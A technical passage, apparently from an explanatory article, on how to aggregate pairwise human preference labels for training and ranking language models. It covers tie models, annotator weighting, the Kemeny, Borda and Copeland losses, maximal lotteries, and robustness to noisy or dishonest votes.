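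Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted these models to about 1.37 million Chatbot Arena comparisons of 129 chatbots, of which 20.4% were ties. One tie parameter for all pairs fitted badly, so they let the tie rate depend on which two chatbots were competing. They describe it with a number of factors, each of which adds one parameter per chatbot. The table gives the typical error in the number of ties per pair under the Rao–Kupper version:

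| Tie model | Parameters | Error on the fitted data | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tie parameter | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| 10 factors | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| 20 factors | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 |

With 20 factors, nearly all of the improvement was overfitting. With 10, the held-out error fell by half, much less than the two orders of magnitude that Ameli and colleagues claim. All 30 statistical models they tried, including Bradley–Terry with ties counted as half wins, produced nearly the same rankings, with rank correlations between 0.96 and 1. A developer who only wants to rank chatbots can therefore keep the half-win method.

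Ties matter more in training. Developers often discard pairs of similar responses before Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) added such pairs back to the training data for two translation tasks and one summarisation task. Ordinary DPO got worse because it had to treat one response in each pair as the winner. Versions based on the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which pull the reward gap of a tied pair towards zero, performed about as well as DPO without the tied pairs and stayed closer to the starting model.

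They also learned to recognise ties. On held-out translation pairs, half of them ties, ordinary DPO trained without ties identified 87% of the clear preferences but only 33% of the ties. The Rao–Kupper version, trained with ties, identified 75% of the clear preferences and 72% of the ties. However, the ties in these experiments were pairs with nearly equal scores from an automatic metric or a reward model. Chen and colleagues therefore show that the new losses can use such pairs, but they don't show that either formula describes when people declare a tie.

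### Annotators of unequal skill

For a choice between two responses, the maximum likelihood estimate is the winner of a weighted majority vote, with the same weights, ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), as in the Kemeny rule for voters of unequal skill. Each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, because a vote for X is pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) times as probable if X is better as it is if Y is better. The ratios of independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that this weighted majority is also the rule most likely to pick the better response if, before the vote, each response is equally likely to be better.

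If three annotators have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first outvotes the other two together. If the first picks X and the others pick Y, the odds are 9 × (2/3)² = 4 to 1 that X is better. It would take six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote the first. The weighted rule is right 90% of the time because it always follows the first annotator, while a simple majority of the three is right 79% of the time.

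An annotator who is right half the time gets zero weight, and one who is right less often gets a negative weight, so a vote for X counts as evidence for Y. The formula is very sensitive to errors in the estimated accuracy when it is close to 0 or 1. If the developer used the observed accuracy, someone who answered all ten test questions correctly would get infinite weight. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer is safer, and gives an estimated accuracy of 11/12 and a weight of 2.40.

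The same idea works for reward models. Let annotator i prefer a to b with probability σ(sᵢ(r(a) − r(b))), where a larger sᵢ means a more reliable annotator. At the best fit, the differences between each annotator's fitted and observed wins for an option, weighted by sᵢ, sum to zero. If every annotator compares every pair equally often, the reward ranks the options in the same order as a Borda count in which annotator i has sᵢ votes.

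These weights make sense only if there is a correct answer. If labels are preferences, pᵢ has no meaning, because someone who prefers Y isn't wrong about it. We could still fit sᵢ, but it would measure how consistently a person's choices follow the common ranking. People with unusual tastes would get small or even negative weights, so the rule would discount the minority's votes where they disagree with everyone else. Developers who estimate accuracy by agreement with the majority should check for this even when they believe there is a correct answer, because this method can't distinguish a rare expert from a careless annotator.

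### Several orderings in one dataset

When the test results suggest several orderings, as they did for the Moral Machine, a developer can fit a mixture of models, each with its own ranking or rewards. Anonymous pairwise labels can't identify the groups in the mixture, so this requires richer data. The problem is easier with full rankings, and Liu and Moitra list algorithms that recover mixtures of two or more Mallows models.

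A mixture model describes the disagreement without resolving it. A perfect mixture model of the five annotators would contain two orderings: X, Z, Y with a weight of 40% and Y, X, Z with a weight of 60%. These are the votes we started with, so Borda still chooses X and Kemeny still chooses Y. The developer therefore needs a separate rule to combine the groups.

If there is a correct answer, at most one of the orderings is right, and it needn't be the most common, so the developer needs outside evidence about which group is competent. If the groups want different things, the developer could serve each its own favourite response, but only if the system can tell which group a user belongs to. Otherwise, the choice of rule is a question of fairness, and fitting the mixture more closely won't answer it.

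### Errors that don't depend on the gap

To allow for accidental clicks, a developer can use a single ordering from Chawla and colleagues' mixture, in which annotators toss a coin with probability α and otherwise follow Bradley–Terry. This changes the voting rule because lopsided results become weaker evidence. With α = 0.1, the fit multiplies each difference between fitted and observed wins by 0.9 when the two responses have equal fitted rewards, but by 0.26 when their rewards differ by 4. For the five annotators, the model still puts X first if α is below about 27%. Above that, X's 5–0 win over Z no longer outweighs its loss to Y, and Y comes first.

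If the error rate is the same for every pair, the model is Condorcet's and the rule is Kemeny. An and colleagues designed a loss for this case that a developer can minimise by gradient descent. For each label it is

σ(−Δ/τ)

where Δ is the preferred response's reward minus the other's, and τ sets the scale. The loss is close to 0 when the rewards clearly agree with the label and close to 1 when they clearly disagree, so the total approximates the number of disagreements. Bradley–Terry's loss, by contrast, keeps growing as a wrong gap gets larger. An and colleagues prove that as τ shrinks, the best rewards approach the Kemeny ranking, or the best approximation to it that the reward model can represent.

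The coin-toss model connects this loss to Bradley–Terry. When α is zero, balanced data give the Borda ranking. As α approaches one, the log-likelihood of each label becomes a constant minus a multiple of σ(−Δ), so maximizing it minimizes σ(−Δ), the Kemeny loss with τ = 1. Borda and Kemeny are therefore the two limits of the same noise model, and the share of random labels determines where a dataset falls between them.

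If rewards can take any value, the Kemeny loss keeps falling as the gaps between them grow, so the sizes of the gaps are no use for training with a penalty for drift. The loss can also have several local minima, and since finding the Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, gradient descent can't be expected to find it every time. Even when gradient descent would eventually find it, stopping too early may give a different rule. For the five annotators, the first steps from equal rewards move the rewards in proportion to the Borda scores, which puts X ahead. Y overtakes X only after Z has fallen well behind.

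An and colleagues also propose a loss for Copeland, which is not the maximum likelihood rule for any noise model with independent votes. The loss gives each label a score between −1 and 1 that levels off quickly as the gap grows, and adds a penalty on the squared gap. Averaging this score over annotators multiplies it by the margin of victory, so a 5–0 win counts five times as much as a 3–2 win, whereas Copeland counts them equally. Minimising the loss over free rewards gives the Kemeny ranking when τ is very small, and the Borda ranking when the penalty is very strong and the data are balanced. For Condorcet's sixty voters, Copeland gives a three-way tie, while the small-τ limit gives B, C, A.

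The theorem that connects this loss to Copeland doesn't remove the difficulty, because it counts a response's wins according to the fitted rewards and doesn't show that those rewards follow the annotators' majorities. A developer who has several labels per pair can get Copeland more directly by keeping only the majority label for each pair and training a Bradley–Terry model on balanced comparisons.

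In An and colleagues' simulations, with five, seven or nine alternatives and a free reward for each, the Kemeny loss came closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did. When labels came from groups with different utilities, the Kemeny loss always chose the Condorcet winner if there was one, while Bradley–Terry often didn't. The Copeland loss recovered the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable but was erratic near ties. These results fit the algebra, because the Kemeny and Copeland rules both choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The simulations didn't train any language models, so they don't show whether either loss works with sparse labels and a neural network.

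### Majority cycles

No set of rewards can reproduce a majority cycle. A developer can instead train a pairwise preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. This model can represent a cycle, but it gives no ranking, so the developer needs another way to decide what the language model should produce.

One answer is a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for the responses. Let M(a, b) be the number of annotators who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery π is maximal if

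Σ π(a) M(a, b) π′(b) ≥ 0 for every other lottery π′

where the sum runs over all a and b. In other words, no other lottery beats it on average. This is the equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick a response and the winner collects the majority's margin. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback aims for the same solution, which remains correct if indifferent annotators choose at random.

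When three responses form a cycle, the lottery gives each a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. For Condorcet's sixty voters, A beats B by 6, B beats C by 24 and C beats A by 10, so the lottery is 60% A, 25% B and 15% C. On the truth-tracking reading with p = 0.6, B is 84% likely to be the best option. The lottery still gives A the highest probability because it is designed so that no alternative has majority support against it, not to estimate which option is best.

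A maximal lottery is hard to defend when a correct answer exists and the cycle comes from random error. In that case more labels would help, and until they are collected, the Kemeny ranking makes better use of the evidence. The lottery is more attractive when annotators want different things. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that it isn't affected by clones and that it satisfies reinforcement, a property that no Condorcet-consistent rule for picking a single winner can satisfy.

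They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons of three colours. On the five-annotator profile, standard reward-based training produced X almost every time and the lottery method produced Y. When three equal groups formed a cycle, the lottery method produced each colour about a third of the time, while standard training settled on one arbitrary colour. These runs show that the algorithms behave as predicted with one prompt and three possible answers, a much easier setting than open-ended text.

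Giving up scalar rewards also makes the system less convenient. Best-of-n sampling with 16 responses needs 16 reward scores, but comparing every pair takes 120 predictions. Developers also can't track a single number to see whether responses are improving.

### Unknown or hostile noise

Sometimes a developer believes a true ranking exists but trusts no particular noise model. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah's *Modal Ranking* (2014) shows that choosing the most frequently submitted ranking recovers the true one, given enough votes, under any reasonable noise model, and that no other rule in a large class does so.

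The modal rule is robust, but it needs far more data than Kemeny. With ten responses and votes from a Mallows model with φ = 2/3, only about one vote in 4,200 matches the true ranking exactly, while about 340 votes are enough for Kemeny. The modal rule also needs complete rankings, which reward-model datasets rarely contain.

Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015), in *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, do without probabilities altogether. They assume only a limit on how far the votes are from the true ranking, and choose the ranking whose worst possible error is smallest. For the five annotators, suppose that the votes reverse at most 1.2 pairs each on average. Three true rankings are possible:

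| Possible truth | Average pairs reversed per vote |
|---|---|
| Y, X, Z | 0.8 |
| X, Y, Z | 1.0 |
| X, Z, Y | 1.2 |

X, Y, Z is one swap from each of the others, while Y, X, Z is two swaps from X, Z, Y. So the rule returns X, Y, Z, which can be wrong about at most one pair. If the developer assumes at most 0.9 reversed pairs, only Y, X, Z remains possible and Y comes first. The choice between X and Y depends on the assumed limit, much as it depended on p in the probabilistic model. Someone who can't choose a limit can still use the Kemeny ranking. It is at least as close to the votes as the truth is, so its distance from the truth is at most twice the votes' average error.

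Votes may also be dishonest, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out a complete defence. With three or more candidates, if a rule for picking a winner can elect any of them and no voter can ever gain by lying, the rule must always pick one particular voter's favourite. Liu and Moitra's robust Mallows estimator instead limits the effect of dishonest votes. It represents each ranking by the positions of the responses, and alternates between estimating these positions and estimating how they vary together, which helps to detect suspicious votes.

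Ordinary pairwise majorities already provide some protection against colluders. With φ = 2/3, honest voters order neighbours correctly 60% of the time. If colluders replace 5% of the votes in a large electorate, the share of correct votes falls to 55% at worst, so the majority is still right. With φ = 0.95, it falls from about 51% to 46%, and the majority can be wrong. Liu and Moitra's method is useful in the second case, but the number of votes it needs grows with the square of the ratio between the number of responses and the share of corrupted votes. For ten responses and 5% corruption, that square is 40,000, before further logarithmic factors.

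### From failure to rule

| Failure | Replacement model | Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators often see no difference | Davidson | Borda, with ties as half wins | Annotators need a "no preference" option |
| Annotators differ in skill | A separate accuracy for each | Majority, Kemeny or Borda with weighted votes | Needs track records, and a correct answer |
| The labels mix several orderings | A mixture of rankings or rewards | None until the developer chooses how to combine the groups | Needs rankings or linked labels |
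| Some labels are random clicks | Bradley–Terry with coin tosses | Moves from Borda towards Kemeny as clicks become more common | The share of random labels must be estimated |
| The error rate is the same on every pair | Condorcet's model | Kemeny | Hard to compute, and gives no usable reward gaps |
| Lasting disagreement creates a cycle | A separate probability for each pair | Maximal lottery | No ranking, and no estimate of the truth |
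| The form of the noise is unknown | A limit on the votes' distance from the truth | The ranking with the smallest worst-case error | The result depends on the limit |
| Some votes are hostile | Mallows plus arbitrary votes | Liu and Moitra's estimator | Needs many full rankings, and is only approximate |
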